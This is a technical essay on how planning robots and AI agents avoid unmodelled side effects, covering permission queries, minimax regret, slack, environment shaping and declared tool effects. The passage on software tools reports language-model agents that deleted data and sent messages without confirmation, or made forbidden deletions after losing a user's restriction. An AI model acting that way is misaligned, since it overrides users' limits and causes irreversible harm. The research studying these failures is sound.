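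The designer could assume that each route might cause unmodelled harm worth up to $D$. If the only options are the carpet route and the long way, and $D$ is above 10, the maximum regret is $D - 10$ for the carpet route and $D + 10$ for the long way. The robot still crosses the carpet, because the allowance for harm is the same for both routes. To avoid the carpet, it needs information from someone who knows that the carpet is there.

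### Side effects as gaps in the model

Saisubramanian and colleagues, in their survey, trace side effects in general to incomplete models. Designers can't foresee every effect, they test robots in settings that differ from the ones where people use them, and users differ in which effects bother them. In South Korea, for example, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. According to the survey, this problem emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia.

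The survey classifies the 2018 permission method as "constrained optimization" for side effects that are irreversible, avoidable, deterministic and observable, and that don't stop the agent from finishing its task. The side effect isn't observable here, because the robot can't see a carpet get dirty if its model doesn't include dirt. The survey notes that constraints, penalties on change and policy updates all rely heavily on the model's accuracy.

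Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein's later paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), defines negative side effects as undesired effects that the agent's model does not include. Under that definition, a dirty carpet in the original switch example would not qualify, because the model includes the carpet and lacks only the user's opinion of it.

The 2022 paper also reverses the priorities of the permission method, which puts the ban before the task. The agent in the 2022 paper does the task nearly as well as it can and, within that limit, reduces harm. The paper covers only side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, such as a dirty rug.

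### Learning a penalty from feedback

The agent in the 2022 paper starts with no knowledge of its side effects. It collects feedback on its actions, fits a statistical model that predicts the penalty for actions nobody has commented on, and plans again. Let $N(\pi)$ be the expected total penalty of a policy, $V(\pi)$ its task value and $V^*$ the highest task value available. The new plan should solve

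$$\min_{\pi}\ N(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^* - V(\pi) \le \delta$$

The slack $\delta$ is the most task value the agent may give up to reduce harm. The user can set it, or the agent can calculate how much it needs to avoid harm altogether. To do this, the agent finds the best policy for the task, removes every action known to have a side effect, and finds the best policy again. The slack is the difference between the two policies' task values. If no policy can do the task without the removed actions, the slack is infinite and the user has to choose a finite one.

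In the switch example, suppose the robot has learned that the user minds a dirty carpet but nothing else. Its best route is worth 10 if it can cross the carpet and 6 if it can't, so it needs a slack of 4. If the user also minds open doors, only the long way remains and the robot needs a slack of 10, which equals the loss that the prohibition imposes on a robot that never asks.

The paper tested several kinds of feedback on two simulated tasks, each on a 15 by 15 grid with five layouts. In the first, an agent pushes a box to a goal as quickly as possible. Pushing the box over one type of surface carries a penalty of 10, and over another, 5. In the second, a car drives to a destination while minimizing a total that grows by 1 with each move at high speed and by 2 with each move at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle carries a penalty of 10 if pedestrians are nearby and 5 otherwise. The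 results are averages over 100 trials.

| Feedback | What the person does | Result when the side effects were avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | Gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | Large reduction in harm after 500 queries |
| Strict approval | Rejects every action with a side effect | Large reduction after 500 queries |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions with severe side effects | Mild side effects remained |
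| Corrections | Stops the agent and names a better action | Needed the fewest samples |
| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task a few times | Did not always reduce harm, even with more demonstrations |

Demonstrations did poorly partly because they cover few states. The agent also assumes that any action that differs from the demonstrator's is harmful, although several actions may be harmless.

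The agent can also learn by trying random actions. In the experiments, it did so with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 at each step, and learned enough in all three cases. But it still needs to receive penalties. A simulator supplied them, so its designer already had to know about the rug. In a real house, the robot would have to dirty the rug to learn about it.

When some harm was unavoidable, the paper set the slack at 15% of the task's expected cost. Strict approval then did worse than before because it doesn't show which of two harmful actions is milder. For example, an agent that must cross one of two rugs needs to know which one the user minds less.

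These experiments used up to 7,000 queries, more than any household user would answer. The 2018 robot, by contrast, asks a single question about a few features. The permission method needs so few answers because its designer has already listed the features and described how each action affects them.

### Slack and regret

Slack and minimax regret both let the robot trade task value against harm, but slack limits only the task value it can give up, while minimax regret limits its largest possible regret, which depends on both task value and harm. In the two-route case, crossing the carpet gains 10 over the long way. With a slack of 5, the robot crosses even if it has learned that the penalty is 1,000, because the long way would lose more task value than the slack allows. With a slack of 10, it takes the long way even if the penalty is 1. A minimax-regret robot that must choose one route takes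 the long way if the penalty could exceed 20.

Slack has the advantage that harm and task value need no common unit. The user can say "take up to five minutes longer to spare the carpet" without assigning a value to the carpet. However, slack limits only the loss of task value and not the harm, whereas the prohibition limits harm to zero but may lose the whole value of the task. Minimax regret limits the total loss from both, but it needs a common unit and a bound on the penalty.

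The 2022 paper points out that its own rule has a weakness, because the agent uses all the slack it is given if this reduces harm even slightly. In the paper's example, avoiding harm altogether requires a slack of half the task's value, while half that slack would leave an expected penalty of only 3. Many users would accept this small penalty, but the slack is calculated without considering that. The paper suggests showing users the results of several slack values and letting them choose.

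*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, by Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, identifies a more serious fault in how the earlier planner applies its slack. The planner applies the limit in each state rather than to the whole plan, allowing only actions whose value is within $(1-\gamma)\delta$ of the best. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95 and a slack $\delta$ of 10, this margin is 0.5. If the robot chooses between the carpet and the long way at a single fork, the value of turning towards the long way is 10 below the best, so the planner excludes it. The robot dirties the carpet even though the total slack would have allowed the detour.

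Srivastava and colleagues showed this in a corridor of four squares. The agent could wrap its box in a protective sheet at a cost of 5, exactly its slack, but the earlier planner never wrapped the box, even with a perfect model of the harm. On larger grids with slacks of 15% to 25%, that planner caused a side effect in about 97% of box-pushing runs and in every driving run.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the success that the 2022 paper reported for the same planner, but the tests differed. The 2022 paper measured the average penalty, while Srivastava and colleagues counted runs with any side effect. Srivastava and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.95, which makes the allowance in each state one fifth as large for the same slack.

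### Feedback about something the agent cannot represent

The 2022 paper also tested penalty models that lack the feature that determines the harm. In the box-pushing task, the model left out the surface type, so the agent could predict penalties only from whether it was pushing the box. In the driving task, the model left out puddles and pedestrians and kept only the car's speed. Without these features, the agents were less able to learn and avoid harm, whatever the source of feedback.

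If the agent's model leaves out the rug, a person's feedback appears contradictory. The person rejects pushing the box over the rug and approves of pushing it over bare floor, but the model represents both as the same action. The agent can only learn that pushing is sometimes bad. If it avoids pushing, it can't do its task, and if it pushes, it dirties the rug.

A penalty model that used the robot's location might do better, because it could learn to avoid the carpeted squares without a feature for the carpet. But it would keep avoiding those squares after the user moved the carpet, and it would have to learn again in the next room. Penalty learning suits a robot whose model includes the carpet but not the harm. If the model leaves out the carpet, penalty learning helps only to the extent that another feature can stand in for it.

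### Changing the house

The user can also protect the carpet without teaching the robot anything, by covering it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, turned this into a procedure:

1. The robot plans for its task alone and shows the user sample runs.
2. The user estimates the harm. If it is tolerable, the procedure stops.
3. Otherwise the user picks the change to the house with the largest reduction in harm minus the cost of making the change. If no change is worth its cost, the procedure stops.
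4. The robot plans again. If it can no longer do the task within its slack, the user undoes the change. The procedure then returns to step 2 with the remaining options.

Suppose a dirty carpet has a penalty of 25, a protective sheet costs 2, and rolling up the carpet costs 4. The user lays the sheet and the robot crosses it. Their combined value is 10 − 2 = 8, compared with 6 for the best route that avoids the carpet. The sheet may also last for many jobs.

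Covering the carpet is what Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call a policy-preserving change, because it affects only features that the robot's plan doesn't depend on. Leaving the carpet out of the robot's model is an advantage here, because the robot won't change its route when the carpet is covered.

The procedure also gives the user a chance to notice what the model lacks. The robot can ask permission only about features in its model, but a user who sees the planned route drawn across the living room can object to any part of it. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) lists a related approach, in which a planner generates several different plans and a person picks the best. In both cases, the user has to recognize the harm from a picture of the plan.

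The 2022 paper tested shaping on the box-pushing task with 24 possible changes, such as covering the rug or moving a vase. After seeing at most five sample runs, the simulated user found a change that prevented all harm without altering the agent's plan. Considering only three dissimilar changes worked about as well as considering all 24. An agent that learned from 500 pieces of feedback did not avoid the harm, but its slack was zero, so it could not take a detour, and it also lacked the feature it needed.

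Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested shaping in a driving task on a 25 by 15 grid, where the possible changes were lowering speed limits and filling potholes, and the car had a slack of 25%. After ten sample runs, shaping prevented all harm when the simulated user could consider every change, but only reduced it when the user could consider at most four. They also tested 10 to 300 cars at once. One filled pothole helps every car that passes, whereas feedback requires someone to supervise each car.

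Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed people online about whether they would tolerate side effects or help to reduce them, and analysed 180 valid responses for each of two products. For a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning, about 77% said they would tolerate the side effect and 74% said they would put up a protective sheet. Of those willing to use the sheet, 64% said they would pay $10 for it. For a self-driving car, 92.5% said they would install a sensor to detect potholes. The products were imagined, and the survey did not test whether people could spot a side effect in a planned route.

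### Side effects that build up along the way

Some harm depends on what the robot has already done. A user may not mind one dirty wheel mark on the carpet but mind twenty. The state "robot on carpet, wheels dirty" is the same each time, so no fixed penalty for that state can represent the user's preference. A penalty of 1 per mark makes twenty marks twenty times as bad as one, when the user's true penalties might be 0 for one mark and 50 for twenty.

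The designer could add a feature for each carpet square that records whether it is dirty, but 20 squares would multiply the number of states by about a million. Srivastava and colleagues instead learn a finite-state controller, a small machine that summarizes the past. It moves between a few nodes as it receives observations such as "fast" or "in a puddle". At the end of a run, it classifies the result as no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. A controller with eight nodes multiplies the number of states by only eight.

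In their box-pushing test, the side effect was mild if the agent dirtied up to 25% of the rug and severe if it dirtied more. They trained the controller on 75 labelled runs and tested it on 305 others. It classified 67% of the test runs correctly with four nodes and 91.4% with eight. The driving test needed 300 training runs, and a controller with seven nodes was 89.3% accurate.

The planner then uses a linear program much like the one for the prohibition, with an occupancy measure $f(u,s,a)$ that also tracks the controller's node $u$:

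$$\max_{f \ge 0} \sum_{u,s,a} r(s,a)\, f(u,s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F_c(f) \le \alpha_c, \qquad V^* - \sum_{u,s,a} r(s,a)\, f(u,s,a) \le \delta$$

The usual flow constraint also applies. $F_c(f)$ is the expected discounted number of side effects of category $c$, and $\alpha_c$ is the number the user will accept. The program includes a slack but works quite differently from the 2022 rule, because its objective is already to maximize task value. The slack therefore never changes which policy is best. It only leaves the program with no solution if avoiding harm would sacrifice too much task value. With every $\alpha_c$ set to zero, the program is in effect a prohibition with a memory and a limit on how much task value may be lost.

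With these zero limits, Srivastava and colleagues simulated each plan 10,000 times. In the driving test, the new method caused none of the side effects that depend on the whole route, while the earlier planner caused them in at least 94% of runs. In the box-pushing test, the new method found no solution with a slack of 15%, but with 20% or 25% it found solutions that caused no side effects.

The controller learns how harm builds up from observations that the designer chooses, and these must include "on the rug". Someone also has to provide labelled examples of harmful runs, so the method suits damage that users can tolerate a few times.

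### Penalties for lost options

Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline, such as the agent doing nothing. It penalizes breaking a vase because no action can bring back the states in which the vase was whole. Attainable utility, a later measure, penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Neither requires a list of what the user minds, which makes them attractive when the user can't be asked.

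According to the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the reachability and attainable utility methods both assume that the agent's model is detailed enough to calculate the change they penalize. In a model without a carpet, the robot can reach the same states after crossing as before, so the reachability penalty is zero. Its ability to pursue other goals in that model is also unchanged. Attainable utility might register an unmodelled harm that gets in the robot's way, such as pieces of a broken vase blocking a corridor, but it would not register a carpet stain, because the stain doesn't obstruct the robot.

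The survey adds that these penalties can be too broad. They ignore human preferences, so they may penalize a welcome change as much as an unwelcome one. The survey describes a method by Shah and colleagues that tries to correct this by inferring preferences from the initial state. If a vase stands unbroken in a busy room, people have presumably been avoiding it. To infer this, the robot must know how the room works and have the vase in its model.

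Klassen and colleagues describe measures of side effects that include the effects on other agents. In one of their examples, a robot truck driving to a factory leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter those squares afterwards. Counting the changed facts would favour the shortest route, whereas counting the goals the animals can no longer reach could favour a longer route that keeps their path open, if the designer can say where the animals want to go.

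They also argue that models learned from data may have far larger vocabularies than hand-written ones, which would let planners identify more side effects before acting. This could reduce omissions like the one that let the robot cross the carpet, but the planning problem would be much larger.

### Permission lists and whitelists

Whitelisting starts from a list of acceptable changes and penalizes all others. In one version, the robot classifies the objects it sees and learns from examples which kinds of change are allowed, such as "closed door to open door". If an action turns a vase into shards and that change is not on the list, the robot receives a penalty.

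The free features in Zhang and colleagues' method are also a whitelist, but they may change in either direction. A whitelist of object changes can allow the robot to mend a vase without allowing it to break one. It also covers all vases, including those the designer has never seen. Like other penalties on change, though, it doesn't stop the robot from making an unlisted change if the gain on the task is large enough.

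A whitelist could catch the dirty carpet even if nobody had thought of carpets, as long as the robot's vision can tell a clean carpet from a dirty one. If it labels both "carpet", the robot detects no change and receives no penalty. Some harm also leaves no visible trace. For example, a memory card looks the same after a robot erases it.

### Software tools that declare their effects

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) applies similar ideas to language models that act through software tools, such as a calendar or a mailbox. In its test environment, each tool has a description of what it reads and writes, and of whether it changes nothing, makes a correctable change, or does something irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email. Before taking an irreversible action, the agent must propose it and wait for the user to confirm.

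These declarations serve the same purpose as the feature lists in a factored MDP, and a program can check a record of the agent's actions against them without a human judge. In the main test, one small model, before training, made 94 deletions and sent messages without confirmation. Training taught such models to ask for confirmation, but this behavior carried over only partly to tools they had not seen. Adding the declarations to the tools' descriptions improved the transfer only a little.

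The declarations make the toolmaker, rather than the agent's designer, responsible for listing features. The toolmaker probably knows more about what the tool does, but the list can still be incomplete. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools which found that existing labels are common but too coarse to show what a call does. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risk of agents' actions, has a similar limit. It counts a side effect only if the action changes something that a contract designates, such as a financial ledger or a database.

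A complete list does not help if the agent loses it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes agents that made forbidden changes, such as deleting emails, after the user's restriction had been dropped from the summary they were working from. An undeclared effect is harder to detect. If moving a meeting also sends a message to every guest and the tool's declaration omits this, the agent moves the meeting without asking, and the check detects no problem.

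## Is minimax regret a sound rule of choice?

Even if the robot's model is complete and its bounds on every penalty are correct, minimax regret may be a poor rule of choice. Decision theorists raised most of the objections soon after Savage proposed the rule in 1951. The objections matter most for a robot that picks its route by regret, but Zhang and colleagues' robot takes the best route it has permission for, so a flaw in the rule can only make it ask a worse question.

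### An unchosen option can change the choice

Suppose the robot knows that its user minds either open doors or dirty carpets, but not both. Route A crosses a carpet. It has a task value of 6, with a penalty of 6 if the user minds dirty carpets. Route B is slower and has a task value of 3. It pushes a door slightly ajar, with a penalty of 1 if the user minds open doors. The robot takes A. Then someone unlocks a second door, which makes route C available, with a task value of 8 and a penalty of 8 if the user minds open doors.

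| Route | Value if the user minds doors | Value if the user minds carpets | Maximum regret without C | Maximum regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 8 | – | 6 |

Adding route C makes the robot switch from A to B, although A and B have not changed. For a user who minds carpets, C raises the best attainable value from 3 to 8, which adds 5 to the regret of both A and B. This was already the worst case for A but not for B, so A's maximum regret rises by the full 5 and B's rises by less.

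The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954, and Luce and Raiffa (1957) quote it in their survey of game theory. He thought an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others.

The effect can also stop a robot from gathering information. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives the example of a delivery robot that has fallen down some stairs with 1,000 cupcakes. Either one cupcake is broken, which the customer will accept, or ten are, which the customer won't. Delivering them gains or loses 10,000, going back for new ones is worth 0, and opening the box to check first reduces the value of the outcome by 4,999. Checking has a maximum regret of 4,999, against 10,000 for each of the other options, so the robot checks. If the robot is also offered a gamble with twice the gains and losses of delivering,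 it doesn't take the gamble, but it delivers without checking, because the maximum regret is now 10,000 for delivering and 14,999 for checking.

Allowing the robot to randomize doesn't remove the problem. If route C were worth 4 instead of 8 to a user who minds carpets, a robot allowed to randomize would never take C, but adding C would still lower its probability of taking A from 4/7 to 3/7.

One could instead compare the options two at a time. In the table, C has a smaller maximum regret than A or B when compared with each separately, so the robot would take C. But Luce and Raiffa show that such comparisons can form a cycle. If three options are worth (10, 5, 1), (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10) in three situations, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

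Manski (2008) defends the rule in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*. He argues that a decision maker wants to do well with the options available and need not care whether the choice agrees with one they would have made from a different set. He also points out that Chernoff did not argue that minimax regret leads to worse results.

Manski's defence is strongest when the list of options is a plain fact, but a robot's list depends partly on what its designer included and how long its planner searched. This dependence is limited, because adding options that do not beat the existing best in any situation never changes how the existing options rank against one another, a property Halpern and Leung include among their axioms. But the robot may still choose one of the added options. In the cupcake example, it checks even though checking is not the best option in either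 situation. The designer can therefore safely leave out a route if some other route is at least as good in every situation, but not merely because it is never the best.

### Forbidden routes and rival questions

If the user has said that the second door must stay shut, route C should not be in the comparison. Otherwise the robot takes B instead of A because of a route it is forbidden to use. If the robot merely lacks permission for C, the route should count only in situations where the user would have allowed it. Zhang and colleagues' regret for questions works this way, since a rival route counts only when the user is willing to let every feature it affects change. Jin and colleagues similarly measure the regret of a rule for assigning job training against the best rule in a permitted class, which budgets or fairness requirements may restrict.

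Zhang and colleagues also compare a question about $k$ features only with other questions about $k$ features. This excludes questions the robot can't ask, but Chernoff's objection still applies to the questions that remain. Suppose carpets 1, 2 and 3 are on separate routes to the switch, with task values of 10, 6 and 5, and the long way is worth 0. The robot may ask about two features. Its planner then finds another route, worth 8, that crosses carpet 3 and also goes through a closed door.

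| Question about | Maximum regret before | Maximum regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Carpets 1 and 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Carpets 1 and 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Carpets 2 and 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Carpet 1 and the door | – | 8 |
| Carpet 2 or 3 and the door | – | 10 |

The robot switches from carpets 1 and 2 to carpets 1 and 3, although it can't use the new route without asking about the door. If the user is equally likely to allow each carpet, independently of the others, the switch is worse, because when the user protects carpet 1, permission for carpet 2 is worth 6 and permission for carpet 3 only 5.

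The size limit can also determine which question the robot asks. In the earlier floor plan where the door route is worth 1, the carpet route 4, and the route that needs both the door and a box 10, a robot that may ask about only one feature asks about the carpet. If the designer adds two-feature questions to the comparison, the robot asks about the door instead, even though it still can't ask a two-feature question. The designer should therefore set the limit to match what the user will tolerate.

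### What each rule gives up

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) studies decision rules through axioms, which are general conditions that a reasonable rule might have to meet. Gustafsson's *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (2022) restates several of these axioms and identifies which rules break them. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) add a condition about bonuses. The table compares minimax regret with maximin and the rule of treating all situations as equally likely.

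| Condition | Minimax regret | Maximin | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option does not change the order of the others | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| A bonus paid in one situation, whatever the choice, changes nothing | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Splitting a situation into two identical ones changes nothing | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| An option that is sometimes better and never worse ranks higher | Fails | Fails | Holds |

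Luce and Raiffa present the bonus condition as the main argument for regret. Under this condition, if the user's employer pays for carpet cleaning this month whatever the robot does, the payment should not affect the robot's route. Savage used a coin-guessing game with a tax and a bonus to make the same point against maximin.

The condition about splitting matters because designers choose how to list the situations. In Gustafsson's example, one option is worth 8 in the first situation and 2 in the second, and another is worth 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the first option has the higher average, 5 against 4. If the designer splits the second situation in two, say into users who mind stains and users who mind wear, each situation has a probability of one third and the second option has the higher average, 5 against 4. Minimax regret picks the first option either way, because its maximum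 regret is 5 and the second option's is 7.

The failure in the last row is easy to repair. It arises when two options have the same maximum regret and one of them is better in some other situation. Manski would discard the inferior option before applying any rule, and he regards minimax regret as one reasonable way to choose among the rest.

Dependence on the list of options cannot be repaired in the same way. Gustafsson proves that no rule can satisfy the first, third and fourth conditions together if it also ranks options consistently and treats two situations alike when neither is more probable. His proof starts with options worth (2, 1) and (1, 2), which must rank equally. Splitting the second situation gives (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), which must still rank equally. The proof then adds a third option, worth (2, 2, 1). It has the same values as (1, 2, 2) with two situations exchanged, so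 these two must rank equally. The third option must therefore also rank equally with (2, 1, 1), although it is better in one situation and worse in none.

Gustafsson concludes that we should reject the condition about splitting, which removes the main objection to equal probabilities. A defender of minimax regret would instead reject the condition about adding options. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of that condition as the sign in someone's behaviour that they lack settled probabilities. This fits the mathematics, because a regret rule with a single set of probabilities is the same as maximizing expected value, and adding options then doesn't change how the existing ones rank.

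### A plan the robot does not keep

The list of options also changes as the robot acts. Suppose it has to pass two carpets. Crossing the first saves 6 and crossing the second saves 4. If the user minds dirty carpets, the penalties are 9 and 7.

| Plan | Value if the user does not mind | Value if the user minds | Maximum regret at the start | Maximum regret after crossing the first carpet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
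| Avoid both | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |
| Cross the first only | 6 | −3 | 4 | 4 |
| Cross the second only | 4 | −3 | 6 | – |
| Cross both | 10 | −6 | 6 | 3 |

The robot sets out to cross only the first carpet. When it reaches the second, it compares the two remaining plans and crosses that one too, although it has learned nothing new. It can no longer avoid both carpets, so the best it can now do for a user who minds is −3 instead of 0, which lowers the regret of crossing both.

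Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, explain procrastination in the same way. A student with an exam in two days plans to play on the first day and study on the second. On the second day, she compares only studying and playing, and plays again.

Their remedy is to keep forgone opportunities (plans that were available at the start) in the comparison. At the second carpet, the maximum regret would then still be 4 for avoiding it and 6 for crossing it, so the robot would keep to its plan. Halpern and Leung prove that an agent never reverses its preferences in this way if it learns nothing and always compares its options with the original plans.

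Some decision theorists consider it irrational to care about options that are gone. Counting those options also fits awkwardly with Manski's defence, under which the agent should consider only the options it has. One can reconcile the two by treating the whole plan as a single choice made at the start. The robot then computes a policy for the entire job, as Regan and Boutilier's linear program does, and follows it without recalculating.

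Halpern and Leung also discuss an agent that predicts its own reversals. In the carpet example, such a robot would foresee that it will cross the second carpet whatever it does at the first. That leaves two plans, crossing both carpets or only the second. Comparing just these, it would cross both, so it would act as it predicted, but both carpets would still get dirty.

If the agent learns something before its later choices, keeping the original list is still necessary but may not be enough. In a variant of the exam example, the student finds out after the first day whether the exam is hard. She initially prefers to study on the second day, but once she finds out, she prefers to play, whether or not the exam is hard.

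To rule this out, Halpern and Leung require conditions on the agent's beliefs, which are represented as a set of probability distributions. The central condition, rectangularity, resembles the condition of the same name for transition probabilities. It requires the set to include every combination of a chance of a "yes" that the set allows, a belief it allows after a "yes", and a belief it allows after a "no". A robot that thinks its user is either strict about everything or relaxed about everything violates this, because none of its distributions combines a strict user's chance of refusing the door with a relaxed user's views on carpets. Halpern and Leung acknowledge that beliefs often fail to meet the condition in practice.

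Permission questions are easier to handle as long as the robot uses no probabilities and the user answers correctly. Each possible situation then determines every answer, so a plan's maximum regret is the largest of its maximum regrets after the possible answers. The robot can therefore find a best plan overall by planning the best response to each answer separately, and it will have no reason to abandon that plan later.

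This works only if the robot always measures regret against the same standard, such as what it would achieve if it fully knew the user's wishes. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with questions of the same size isn't a fixed standard for a robot that asks its questions one at a time, because the robot has fewer questions left after each one.

In the floor plan with the door, carpet and box, the 2018 rule can go wrong if the robot may ask two questions, one after the other, and applies the rule to each as if it were the last. It asks about the carpet first. If the user protects the carpet, the robot has one question left and can't get both permissions it needs for the route worth 10, so it may end up 9 below what full knowledge would give. It should ask about the door first, then about the box if the user says yes or the carpet if the user says no. It would then fall short by at most 3.

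### How likely is the worst case?

Minimax regret also ignores how likely each situation is, so a robot with a penalty bound of 15 crosses the carpet even when nine in ten users mind. Chernoff complained that under this rule a tiny advantage in one situation can outweigh a large one in another. Suppose three routes are worth (0.1, 0), (0, 99) and (100, −10) across two situations. Their maximum regrets are 99.9, 100 and 109, so the robot takes the first, even though it is worth only 0.1 more than the second in one situation and 99 less in the other.

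Minimax expected regret lets the designer use partial knowledge. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions over the situations, and the robot minimizes the largest average regret that any of them gives:

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_i p_i\, R(\pi; i)$$

This rule is the expected-value rule if the set contains one distribution, and ordinary minimax regret if it contains every distribution. In the carpet example, with a saving of 10 and a penalty of 15, suppose the designer is confident that between 80% and 95% of users mind the robot crossing. The maximum expected regret is then 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the long way and 0.95 × (15 − 10) = 4.75 for crossing, so the robot stays off the carpet.

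The rule can also improve the choice of questions without lifting the prohibition. In the original switch example, a robot that may ask about one feature asks about the carpet. Suppose the designer knows that at most one user in ten would allow a dirty carpet and at least eight in ten would let the robot open door d2, and treats the two permissions as independent. The maximum expected regret is then 4 for the carpet question and 0.68 for the door question, so the robot asks about the door.

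But the designer has to justify where a set of distributions ends, for example why 80% is possible and 79% is not. The usual way of updating such a set, which revises each distribution separately, can also leave the range of predictions as wide as it was before the evidence. Halpern and Leung describe a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 25% and 75%. After 100 tosses, the set of possible chances for the next toss is the same as before.

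Their weighted version deals with both problems. Each distribution $p$ has a weight $\alpha_p$ between 0 and 1, and the robot minimizes the largest weighted average regret:

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \alpha_p \sum_i p_i\, R(\pi; i)$$

After an observation, the robot multiplies each weight by the probability its distribution gave that observation, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.

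Suppose a strict user minds any given change with probability 0.9 and a relaxed user with probability 0.2, and both hypotheses start with a weight of 1. In the carpet example with a penalty of 15, the maximum weighted regret is 4.5 for crossing and 8 for the long way, so the robot crosses. If the user has just refused permission to open a door, the weight of the relaxed hypothesis drops to 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The maximum weighted regret of the long way then falls to 1.78 while that of crossing stays at 4.5, so the robot takes the long way, whereas without weights it would still cross.

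As evidence accumulates, the weighted rule approaches the expected-value rule, provided that all the observations come from the same stable source. A household where a different person answers each time would violate this assumption. Adding an option can still change the choice under either version of minimax regret.

### The case for doing without a prior, and the Bayesian answer

Defenders of minimax regret argue that designers often have no credible probabilities. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, consider agents that may know only bounds on how much others value something, and they regard minimax regret as the most natural rule for this case. Assuming equal probabilities instead can determine which choice is best. In the cupcake example, equal probabilities make checking the best choice by a margin of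 1, but delivering is best if the probability of one broken cupcake is 0.51, and going back is best if it is 0.49. Minimax regret recommends checking without requiring anyone to justify a probability.

Bayesians answer that a robot can't avoid acting as if it had probabilities, so the designer should state them. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximizing expected utility with some set of probabilities. A robot that breaks the axioms may make choices that no probabilities could justify, as it did when it took route B once C became available. Whatever the chance that the user minds doors, either A or C is better than B on average, by at least 1.

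A defender can reply to this example by letting the robot choose at random. It then takes A with probability 3/7 and C with probability 4/7, which lowers its maximum regret from 5 to about 3.43, and it never takes B. Manski replies more generally that Savage's theorem describes someone who already has a complete set of preferences, so an agent without probabilities can't use it to decide which preferences to adopt. He accepts that maximizing expected utility is reasonable but sees no reason to give it special status.

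For household robots, probabilities are easier to accept for choosing questions than for choosing actions. A designer could survey users about which changes they allow, and estimate weights where the data are thin. If the figures are wrong for a particular user, a robot that follows the prohibition and uses them only to choose questions asks a less useful question and perhaps takes a slower route. A robot that also uses them to choose its route may dirty the carpet of the one user in twenty who minds.
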